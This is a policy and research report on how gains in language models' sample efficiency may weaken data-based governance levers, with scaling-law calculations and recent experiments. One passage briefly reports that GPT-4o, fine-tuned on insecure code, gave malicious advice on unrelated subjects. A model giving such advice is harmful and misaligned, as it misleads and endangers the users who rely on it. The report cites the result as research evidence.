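# Sample efficiency gains and the erosion of data-based levers on AI development

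## Data as a point of control over AI, and the argument that it is weakening

AI systems learn from training data, which for language models is mostly text. Developers need a great deal of it, which gives other people some influence over how AI develops. A publisher can charge for its archive, and a regulator can ask where a dataset came from. Developers can also leave out dangerous material so that a model never learns it. Sample efficiency is how well a system performs for a given amount of training data. As it improves, developers can reach the same performance with less data, and some researchers have warned that control over data may then matter less.

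### How a language model is made

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Developers train models in stages, which differ in how much data they need and who can supply it.

Curation is the choice, before any training, of what goes into a dataset. Developers and data workers gather raw material, much of it from the web, and clean it. Filtering is the part of curation that removes material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, lists duplicates, harmful content and examples containing dangerous knowledge among the material developers remove.

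Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes how its developers gathered about 9 trillion tokens and trained on a mix of 6 trillion, or roughly 4.5 trillion English words. Building this base model took more than 90% of the project's computing. The developers considered only sources large enough to make a difference at that scale, and kept small but valuable ones for a later stage. A small archive of good data therefore matters little in pretraining, though it may matter a good deal afterwards.

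Post-training shapes the base model's skills and behaviour using smaller, chosen datasets or graded tasks. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, and may also reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The grades come from human judgement or, in mathematics and code, from automatic checks. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small dataset, such as a collection of medical scans. People other than the original developer can also fine-tune a model, and they can do so on their own machines if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters.

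### Who supplies the data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes a supply chain behind these stages. Producers, including social media users, journalists, researchers and businesses with websites, create the raw material. Aggregators collect it in bulk. Common Crawl, for example, copies large parts of the web. Processors, often in-house teams at AI companies, clean and structure the data. Vendors sell or license data, ranging from picture libraries such as Getty Images to suppliers of specialised training data such as Scale AI. Developers then train models on the result.

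A newspaper article might reach a developer through a paid licence, a public web crawl, or the developer's own scraping software. Somebody could set a condition on any of these routes, but it would not apply to the others. Some companies, such as Google and Meta, both aggregate data and develop models, so they need to ask fewer outsiders for data.

### Quantity, source and content

A data-based lever is a rule, contract or practice that steers AI development by controlling the quantity, source or content of training data.

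Quantity levers depend on how much data a developer uses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) suggests requiring developers to tell the government when they train on more than a set amount of data, and having the resulting models evaluated. The idea is based on laws that already use thresholds of computing power.

Source levers govern where developers get training data and on what terms. They include licences and rules about provenance, which is the record of where the data came from and how the developer obtained it. China, for example, requires that training data come from lawful sources (Singhal 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*).

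Content levers control what a model can learn from its training data. Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes, as a language model is trained on text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans.

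The categories overlap. For example, a rule that only vetted researchers may obtain certain virus data selects the data by its content and restricts it by controlling the source. The distinction is still useful because a change in training methods can defeat one kind of control but not another.

### Data compared with computing power

Most proposals for governing AI through its inputs have focused on computing power, or compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why by comparing the inputs to AI on four properties: whether an authority can detect the input, exclude people from it and measure it, and whether few suppliers control it. Compute rates high on all four, while data rates low on detectability and concentration of supply and medium on the other two.

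A supercomputer for training AI is hard to hide because it holds tens of thousands of chips and can draw dozens of megawatts. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only one other company, ASML, produces. A dataset, by contrast, can fit on a few hard drives and may have millions of original producers.

Chips are also what economists call rival goods, because while one developer uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Data is non-rival, so a thousand developers can train on the same book at once. Data is also easy to copy, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. Sastry and colleagues note that societies mostly rely on intellectual property, contracts and criminal law to stop unwanted copying, and that these work imperfectly, especially across borders.

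The medium rating for excludability covers two different cases. Owners can keep unpublished data, such as a hospital's internal records, private quite effectively, but it is nearly impossible to withdraw data once it has been published, for example on a public web page.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the judgement that compute is governable in ways that data, algorithms and trained models are not. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer algorithms could let developers spread a very large training run over scattered hardware and so avoid the registration and monitoring of big clusters. Compute also reveals little about what a model has learned. Singhal proposes combining the two approaches, with governments setting rules on data in advance and using compute, which is easier to observe, to find the training runs that need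 checking.

### Why some authors still favour data

One argument for using data as a point of control is that scale is a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that small models can match much larger ones when they have sufficiently specific data, and so avoid rules based on parameter counts or computing operations. In one of their examples, models must pick out the part of an image that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on overlap between the predicted and true regions, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is good evidence against treating size as a proxy for capability, but weaker evidence for the importance of data, since the two models differ in design as well as in training.

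Experiments that change the data but keep the starting model provide more direct evidence. Singhal cites one in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow dataset of insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Bloomfield and colleagues report a similar experiment on Evo 2. When researchers fine-tuned it on the human-infecting viruses that its developers had left out, it became better at predicting other such viruses that it had not seen.

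Regulating data also has practical advantages. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that regulators can apply rules on data before a model acquires a dangerous ability, and at several places along the supply chain, whereas they can test a finished model only afterwards. Gupta and colleagues add that laws already cover some of the most worrying material, including personal information, classified documents and images of child sexual abuse. Governments could extend those laws to training without first agreeing on what counts as a "frontier" model.

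In early 2025 there were reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing returns, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models at the time were trained on roughly 15 trillion. Caputo suggests that if the supply of data became the binding limit, regulators could focus on it as a bottleneck, as they had on scarce chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) takes up the suggestion. It argues that limits on total compute may not stop powerful AI from spreading, and names data as one possible alternative.

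Caputo, however, calls data in general "unlikely to be the main obstacle" to progress, partly because developers can generate more of it. Caputo suggests that specialised sources might prove essential for particular risky capabilities, and that those sources could be worth regulating. Use of sensitive data could trigger a duty to report. Alternatively, a government or private body could hold the data and give access only to vetted researchers, ideally with some way of tracing leaks.

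Bloomfield and colleagues propose a five-tier system for controlling data on pathogens. The lowest tier covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, while the highest covers data on virus variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or better evade immunity than known natural strains. To use data in the upper tiers, researchers would bring their code to a secure facility and leave the data there. Bloomfield and colleagues think such controls may be "among the most high-leverage interventions" available, because computing power and code are widely accessible while this kind of data takes money and laboratory expertise to produce. The scheme would apply only to newly created data, which avoids having to recall what is already public.

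### The erosion argument

Several of these authors name conditions under which their own proposals would fail. The erosion argument puts those conditions together:

1. The data needed for a given capability falls.
2. What is still needed can be replaced by model outputs or generated data.
3. The lever works only because developers need data that others control.
4. The lever cannot be re-aimed as fast as the need falls.

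The conclusion is that data-based levers weaken as sample efficiency improves. Under premises 1 and 2, developers will depend less on other people's data. Under premise 3, data will therefore give less control over AI development, and under premise 4, that control can't be restored in time.

Falling data needs most threaten levers based on data quantity. Suppose a law requires a report from anyone who trains on more than 10 trillion tokens, and better methods later produce the same capability from 1 trillion. The developer would no longer have to report. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, call the wider availability of a given level of performance the access effect. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that developers could also assemble a smaller dataset covertly.

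Replacement (premise 2) affects source levers most, especially provenance rules. It can happen through distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, or more broadly through synthetic data, which a model or program produces in place of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, reports that stronger models now write better example answers for teaching a model to follow instructions than most human writers can at scale, though people remain essential at the edge of what models can do. Supply-chain rules assume that data passes from a producer to a developer. When a developer generates its own data, there is no handover for a regulator to inspect.

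Premise 3 is that a lever gets its force from a developer's dependence on the data. A publisher can set a price for its archive if a developer wants the archive and cannot get an adequate substitute elsewhere. Licences and other contracts are therefore the most exposed if that dependence weakens, since the owner's power comes from being able to refuse access. Controlled access to pathogen data relies on the same dependence. The premise applies less obviously to a developer that filters its own dataset, because no outside party is withholding data.

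Every kind of lever is hard to update. Caputo warns that rules tied to one technical assumption go out of date when the technology changes direction. A quantity threshold needs only a new number, but content levers are harder to update because somebody first has to find out which data now matters. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that dangerous capabilities depend on closely related data, especially laboratory measurements of what a virus does. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and that their tiers would need revision if models could generalise well enough from such limited data. They want an expert board to revisit the rules regularly. But by the time a board adds a type of data to the list, laboratories may have published much of it, and the new rule would cover only what they produce afterwards.

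## What sample efficiency means and how it changes the value of data

Premise 1 of the erosion argument is that developers need less data over time to reach a given capability. Several kinds of progress can look like this, but some leave developers as dependent on data as before.

### What counts as sample efficiency

The data multiplier measures the size of a gain in sample efficiency. It is how many times as much data the older method would need to match the newer one. If the older method needs 10 billion tokens to reach a level that the newer one reaches with 2 billion, the multiplier is five.

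Sample efficiency is different from compute efficiency, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) define in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* as the performance a developer gets for a given amount spent on training compute. One can rise while the other falls. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) gave every method they tested the same 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. Their best recipe trained several models on that text, passing over it many times, and averaged the models' predictions. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimate that a standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. For the best group they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the figure was 3.75. This approach saves data by using far more compute, so it helps only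 developers with enough spare computing power.

Better methods are harder to distinguish from better data. Tucker and colleagues count improvements in data quality, such as those from better sensors, as efficiency gains. This fits the bare definition, since performance per token goes up, but gains from better data affect data-based levers differently from gains from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that Li and colleagues compared pretraining datasets in 2024 and reported a tenfold efficiency gain from their own web dataset, DCLM. A developer can get this kind of gain by switching datasets, without changing how the model learns, but then depends on having the better dataset. That dataset becomes more valuable, as do the people who can make more like it, whereas a better learning method makes everybody's data go further.

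The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, and he doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years. He notes that AI companies pay specialists, through data suppliers, to write example tasks and marking schemes. This trade already earns billions of dollars a year. If Patel is right, developers have changed who supplies their data more than they have reduced their dependence on it.

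Models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) tested a model called Chinchilla on a benchmark of factual questions without letting it look anything up. It answered 16.6% correctly with no examples in the prompt, 31.5% with five and 35.5% with 64, with no change to its parameters. The knowledge in its answers came from the 1.4 trillion tokens it had already trained on, so counting only the examples in the prompt would badly underestimate how much data the performance required.

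### A simple model of data and performance

Tucker and colleagues model an AI system's performance as a function, f(d), of the amount of data d it is trained on. They assume that more data always helps and that, past some point, each addition helps less than the one before. They leave out the cost of computing.

An improvement in sample efficiency changes the curve, and they suggest two simple models of the change. In the additive version, performance becomes f(d + c), as if every developer had received c extra units of data. This suits cases where developers add simulated data, or where training on one task helps with another. In the multiplicative version, performance becomes f(ad), where the data multiplier a is greater than 1, as if every developer had a times as much data. This suits methods that pick out the most informative examples to learn from.

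Some evidence supports the multiplicative version for pretraining. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments on datasets from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply roughly the same multiplier at every size. They call this analysis preliminary, and it rests on four dataset sizes, all tiny by current standards.

Both versions produce an access effect, where a given performance takes less data, and a performance effect, where the same data gives better performance. If a is 10, a firm that needed a billion tokens to build a product can now build it with 100 million, while a firm that keeps using a billion tokens gets what 10 billion would have given it before. The erosion argument relies on the access effect. But the model doesn't imply that developers will use less data, and the performance effect gives them a reason to keep using as much.

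### Why data-rich firms may gain more

Tucker and colleagues think better sample efficiency would only partly level the field for newcomers, who usually have less data, mainly because some firms gain more than others from the same improvement in performance. An improvement that raises users' engagement by 5% brings in more money for a firm with a billion users than for one with a million, and the firms with the most data also tend to have the most users and products.

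Performance thresholds can also favour the leaders. A self-driving car has little value as a mass product until it performs well enough to go on sale. If a gain in sample efficiency lifts only the two or three firms with the most data over that threshold, they have the market to themselves, at least for a while. And if customers all choose the best product, a gain that every firm shares leaves the ranking unchanged.

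The effect near a performance ceiling is less clear. Pilz and colleagues, who apply the same model to compute, argue that a ceiling lets smaller actors catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress there. Tucker and colleagues had already argued that small gains near a ceiling can be worth a lot. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. That difference matters for authorising payments by face recognition, for example, but much less for sorting holiday photographs.

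All this assumes that everyone gets the same multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues have since found that some algorithmic gains grow with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate by extrapolation that total efficiency has improved about 3,360 times since 2012 at a computing budget typical of notable models in 2023, but perhaps 20 times at a very small budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats past progress as largely biased toward large scales. This is indirect evidence about who gains from better use of data, because it concerns compute efficiency and the largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had only 29 million parameters.

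### What one more token is worth

The marginal value of data, meaning the improvement a developer gets from a little more of it, matters to anyone who sells or withholds data. Tucker and colleagues argue that an additive gain in sample efficiency lowers this value and that a multiplicative gain raises it, "because of the chain rule". The first claim follows from their assumption of diminishing returns. The calculation below, which is original to this report, shows that the second is not true in general.

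By the chain rule, the slope of f(ad) is a × f′(ad), where f′ is the slope of the original curve. The factor a raises the marginal value, because each new token is equivalent to a tokens before the gain. But the developer is also further along the curve, at ad instead of d, where diminishing returns make the slope smaller. Which effect is larger depends on the shape of the curve.

Suppose that performance grows as d^p, where d is the amount of data and p is between 0 and 1, and that a sample efficiency gain makes d data points as useful as ad were before. The marginal value of data is p × d^(p−1) before the gain and a × p × (ad)^(p−1) after it, so it rises by a factor of a^p. With a = 10 and p = 0.5, it roughly triples, so Tucker and colleagues are right in this case.

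Researchers who pretrain language models usually measure loss, a model's prediction error, which falls toward a floor as training data grows. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as d^−b, where d is the number of training tokens, and a gain in sample efficiency multiplies the effective number of tokens by a. One more token then reduces the loss by b × d^(−b−1) before the gain and by a × b × (ad)^(−b−1) after it, so the gain multiplies the marginal value of a token by a^−b, which is less than 1. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b at 0.28. With a = 10, the factor is 0.52, so each extra token reduces the loss by about half as much as it did before the gain.

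The result does not depend much on the exact exponent. Kim and colleagues found values as low as 0.23. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports 0.34 from a new fit to the Chinchilla experiments, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.37. Across that range, a tenfold gain leaves between 43% and 59% of the old marginal value.

The same method gives the effect of an additive gain. If c is nine times d, the comparison is fair because the developer again has the equivalent of ten times as much data. Tucker and colleagues mention that some researchers find that performance grows with the logarithm of d, which is the borderline case.

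| How performance depends on data | Marginal value after a tenfold multiplicative gain | Marginal value after an additive gain of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as d^0.5 | 3.2 times the old value | 0.32 times |
| Grows as log d | Unchanged | 0.10 times |
| Loss falls as d^−0.28 | 0.52 times | 0.05 times |

In every row, the additive gain is ten times worse for a seller. A method that learns more from each token still needs tokens, while generated data that serves the same purpose competes with the seller's data. Premise 2 (replacement) therefore threatens the price of data more than premise 1 does.

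This result can reverse, however, because buyers do not pay for loss itself. If the error rate falls as d^−0.28, the number of tasks a system completes before an error grows roughly as d^0.28. For a developer who values that number, a tenfold multiplicative gain in sample efficiency makes an extra token 1.9 times as valuable. For a developer who values a lower error rate, the same gain nearly halves the token's value. A company selling driving data to a carmaker, for whom rare failures are ruinous, might therefore benefit from better sample efficiency. A publisher selling ordinary prose to a developer who is content with today's quality probably would not, since that developer could reach the same quality with a tenth of the text.

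Withholding data is different from selling a little more of it. If somebody could withhold all the data, a multiplicative gain would not help the developer, because ten times zero is zero, while an additive gain would still leave the developer with c. In practice, most owners hold a small share of the available text, and the formulas treat their tokens as interchangeable with everyone else's. The formulas don't apply to the owner of the only measurements of some virus, whose data may have no substitute. Tucker and colleagues add that firms may become more reluctant to give up data they already hold, for example by resisting deletion requests, because its total value rises even where its marginal value falls.

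### How much data a larger model can save

The exponent of 0.28 comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for predicting a model's loss from its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of very different sizes, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with more than 16 billion, and gave them between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted this formula to the results, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

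L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the next word of a text isn't fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training data.

Training takes about 6 × N × D computing operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must train a larger model on less data. At the best split between size and data, a slight shift in either direction makes almost no difference to the model's loss. Making the model 1% larger cuts the size term by 0.34%, and using 1% less data raises the data term by 0.28%. For these changes to cancel out, the size term must be 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term.

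Developers often use a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The law at first increased demand for data. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Compute efficiency improved because they used more data, and Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

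The law also limits how much data a developer can replace with a larger model. At the best split, the size term is 0.82 times the data term. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its original value without increasing the loss. Since the data term varies as D^−0.28, the developer can then reduce the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel makes the same argument and rounds the answer to ten. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in model size, and further savings require much more compute. A model with ten times the parameters needs 3.7 times less data and 2.7 times as much compute. One with a hundred times the parameters needs 6 times less data and 17 times as much compute.

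Later corrections to the law do not remove this limit. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, give a limit of 7.1. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) object that the equation treats model size and data as independent, and they show that its errors are largest when one is very large relative to the other. The same calculation with their revised formula gives limits between 2.6 and 8.6, depending on the set of training runs they fitted.

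The calculation starts from the best split for a given training budget, but many developers deliberately depart from that split, which makes them an important exception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more data than the split calls for because small models are cheap to run. According to Kim and colleagues, some use as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, the Chinchilla formula implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 200, and the formula of Videau and colleagues implies 120 to 190. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that if data became scarce or expensive, some developers could use much less of it by training models that cost more to run.

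Even a factor of 200 is small compared with the gap in sample efficiency between models and people. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

Larger models also do not automatically need less data. The Chinchilla experiments used less than one epoch, or full pass, of the available text. When Kim and colleagues trained larger and larger models on repeated passes over 200 million tokens, the loss eventually rose, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models were overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. To get steady gains from size, the researchers had to increase weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to as much as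 30 times its usual value. That change allowed a multiplier of 2.29, and averaging several models raised it to 5.17.

Premise 1 therefore depends mostly on new training methods. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods that raise the exponents in their law. A method that only lowers the 410.7 in the data term gives every developer the same multiplier, as in f(ad). If a method raised the exponent of 0.28, the multiplier would grow with the size of the dataset. The firms with the most data would then gain the most.

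## How fast AI is learning from less data

Computing power for AI is growing much faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that usable web text grows about 3% a year, while pretraining compute roughly quadruples. If both rates held for five years, developers would have roughly a thousand times as much compute but only 16% more text.

Under the Chinchilla law, a developer who quadruples compute needs about twice as much data to keep the best split between model size and data. If compute quadrupled every year, demand for text would double every year while supply barely grew. This gives developers a strong reason to build models that learn more from the text they already have. Premise 1 of the erosion argument depends on how well they can do this.

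### Learning more from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues built up their method in steps, each time measuring the loss on text that was not in the training data. They began with the standard practice of training a model on the same 200 million tokens several times. Extra epochs helped only until the models overfitted, and the best loss from this approach was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then raised the weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, tuning it together with the number of epochs and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for each model size. With this tuning, larger models again did better than smaller ones. They estimate that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43.

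Kim and colleagues next averaged the predictions of a group of models, called an ensemble. Each model trains on the same text, but in a different order and from different random starting parameters. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, while models trained separately learn different ones. The ensemble worked best when each member was slightly overfitted, with about twice the epochs and half the weight decay that were best for a single model. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, is 3.17, which gives the data multiplier of 5.17.

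An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used a form of distillation. They had the ensemble generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new model on the mixture. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's was 3.36, and the best ordinary model of the same size had reached 3.57. The new model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, and the developer needs the extra compute only during training. All the generated text derived from the same 200 million tokens, so the gain came from better learning and not from a new source of data.

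Kim and colleagues also report a much larger multiplier, 17.5, for mathematics. They continued pretraining Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model, on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

That comparison favors the ensemble because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used settings from the researchers who released the dataset, while Kim and colleagues tuned their own. On the 4 billion tokens, better settings and repetition raised a single model's average from 30.6% to 35.8%. A tuned run on all 73 billion tokens might also have scored higher, which would make the multiplier smaller. The later conference version of the paper omits this comparison from its abstract and main text, though it keeps the 5.17 figure.

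### The Slowrun contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open challenge to get the lowest possible loss from 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. Its data multiplier, which is how many times more data a standard recipe would need to reach the same loss, started at 2.4. By 19 March 2026 it had reached 10, which means the winning method matched a standard recipe trained on a billion tokens. That method was an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each.

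Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, get many different models from one long training run, which takes less compute than training every member of an ensemble from scratch. They repeatedly raise the learning rate, which pushes the model away from its current solution, and then lower it so that the model settles into a new one. They save a copy each time. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. Finally, they use held-out text to decide how much weight each copy gets. The copies with the highest weights are often not the best individually, but they make up for one another's mistakes.

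With 256 epochs in total, this method reached a multiplier of about 12, compared with 10 for an ordinary ensemble trained for the same number of epochs. With 960 epochs, it reached 12.9. The multiplier was 16 when measured by average accuracy on three simple benchmarks.

The last part of the gain, from a multiplier of 12 to 12.9, took nearly four times as much training. Over 960 epochs, the models processed 96 billion tokens to save about 1.2 billion tokens of new text. The ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every copy in it has to process each request. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one model, as Kim and colleagues did, but they did not try it.

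The step from 5.17 to 12.9 does not measure nine months of progress, because the two multipliers use different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their method with a recipe that already repeated the data, and they had tuned that recipe's model size and number of epochs. Slowrun's baseline is the recipe from nanochat, a small open project, and a weaker baseline gives a larger multiplier.

### Where repetition stops helping

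Repeated text is less useful than new text, and several groups measured the difference in late 2026. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models on repeated text and calculated how much fresh text would have given the same loss. For example, if five epochs over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch over 3 billion, the 4 billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 2 billion fresh ones, so each is worth half a fresh token.

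A second epoch turned out to be worth nearly as much as new text, between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token for each repeated one. The value fell with further epochs. Chai and Xiong call the point where repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, the critical epoch count. It follows roughly this formula, where D is the number of training tokens including repeats and N is the number of parameters:

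critical epoch count = 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

This gives five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. At that point, training for five epochs has the same effect as having 3 times as much unique text, and training for ten has the same effect as having 5.5 times as much. Simple repetition can therefore usefully increase the effective amount of data without ensembling. Small models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter might tolerate more repetition, but the experiments did not test ratios above 300.

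Larger models tolerate less repetition of their training data. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The damage from repetition grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks with the amount of unique text per parameter, so a large model trained on a small corpus soon stops benefiting from more epochs. This limits how far a developer can make up for missing data by building a bigger model.

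Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats across the whole training run. Repetition also lost its value faster when the text was more predictable.

These limits seem to conflict with the 960 epochs of *q0* because Chai and Xiong kept to one training recipe and one model at a time. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) helps explain why ensembles can train for more epochs. In its experiments on 10 million to 100 million tokens, a single model did best after about 9 to 14 epochs and then got worse. Averaging several models delayed and reduced this decline.

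Their theory, which they derive for a simplified kind of model, splits the error into two parts. One part differs from model to model, and averaging ten models cuts it to a tenth. The other part is common to all the models, partly because they learned from the same text, and averaging cannot remove it. For example, adding more models will not help if every model has missed something because the text did not contain it. Late in training, the growth in error comes mostly from differences between models, which is why an ensemble can be trained for longer.

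More compute can even make a model worse if the training recipe does not change with it. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that an earlier recipe, using 100 million tokens, reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 computing operations, after which the loss rose. They fixed this by adjusting weight decay and learning rate to the size of the run and by adding ensembles. Their loss was 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much.

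### From millions of tokens to trillions

Leading models train on 15 trillion tokens or more. Slowrun uses 100 million, Baron and colleagues used up to 400 million, and Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion. It is unclear whether their multipliers would hold with ten thousand times as much data or more.

The curves that Kim and colleagues fitted suggest a constant multiplier, because their exponents and floors are similar. But small errors in the fits matter a great deal when the curves are extended to 15 trillion tokens. At that point the standard recipe is only about 0.04 above the best one, a gap smaller than the uncertainty of 0.07 in the fitted floors, which range from 1.89 to 1.96. The multiplier at 15 trillion tokens could be much more than 5, or there could be no gain at all.

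Small experiments can also understate a method's gains when those gains grow with scale, as the transformer's did. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that saves half the compute in a tiny training run but 99.9% in a very large one.

The size of the ensemble is also a practical obstacle. The best one that Kim and colleagues actually trained had 7 billion parameters in total for 200 million tokens, or 35 parameters per token. At the same ratio, 15 trillion tokens would need 525 trillion parameters, about a hundred times the size that Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, guesses for today's leading models. Distillation makes the final model smaller, but the full ensemble must still be trained first.

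So the largest multipliers are most likely to matter first where the whole dataset is small. A specialised archive or a collection of laboratory measurements may contain only a few hundred million tokens, and a well-funded developer could afford to train on it in this way. However, the experiments used mostly web text, and specialised data may behave differently.

At the frontier, growing demand for data could offset a gain of this kind. If demand doubles each year, a multiplier of 5.17 covers about two and a half years of growth, and one of 12.9 covers less than four. Premise 1 is stronger for a developer who only wants to match a level that others have already reached.

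### Small datasets in post-training

In post-training, repeating a small set of examples many times can work better than training once on a much larger set. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned existing models on long worked solutions, mostly written by stronger models. It kept the number of training steps fixed at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. Olmo 3 7B, trained for 128 epochs on 400 examples, beat the same model trained once on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The 400 examples contained at most 4 million tokens.

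Part of the explanation is that the model learned to finish its answers. After a single pass over 51,200 examples, it completed only 24% of them before running out of space. After 32 passes over a smaller set, it completed about 89%. The model also learned about as well from examples with wrong final answers as from correct ones. Both results suggest that it mainly learned how to lay out a long solution, using knowledge it already had from pretraining.

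The gains levelled off once the model could reproduce the training examples almost perfectly. The average score of one smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 29% after 8 epochs to 12% after 128. More examples could still help if training was long enough to repeat them. In a test with solutions from a strong teacher model, the highest share of problems solved in at least one attempt rose from 55% to 67% when Kopiczko and colleagues allowed four times as many training steps and used more examples.

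The experiment shows that somebody with a capable open-weight model can teach it a demanding way of working from a few hundred examples. A rule that applied only above some large number of fine-tuning examples would not cover this kind of training. However, the result should not be read as a data multiplier of 128. The comparison fixes the number of training steps, so the model with 51,200 examples was trained on each of them only once and may have needed more steps. The base model had also already been trained on trillions of tokens.

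Reinforcement learning can also produce a large amount of training material from a short list of problems. The model attempts each task repeatedly, and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that succeed. Patel notes that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task. But the model must already succeed some of the time, or there is nothing to reinforce. Patel thinks this is why AI companies still buy so many expert demonstrations.

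### Better text or better methods

These results show what researchers can do when they set out to save data, but not how much of AI's past progress came from learning more from each token. Patel and Han (2026), on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* site, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. They collected public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. The earliest combination was the GPT-2 recipe with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest was the OLMo 2 recipe with UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection.

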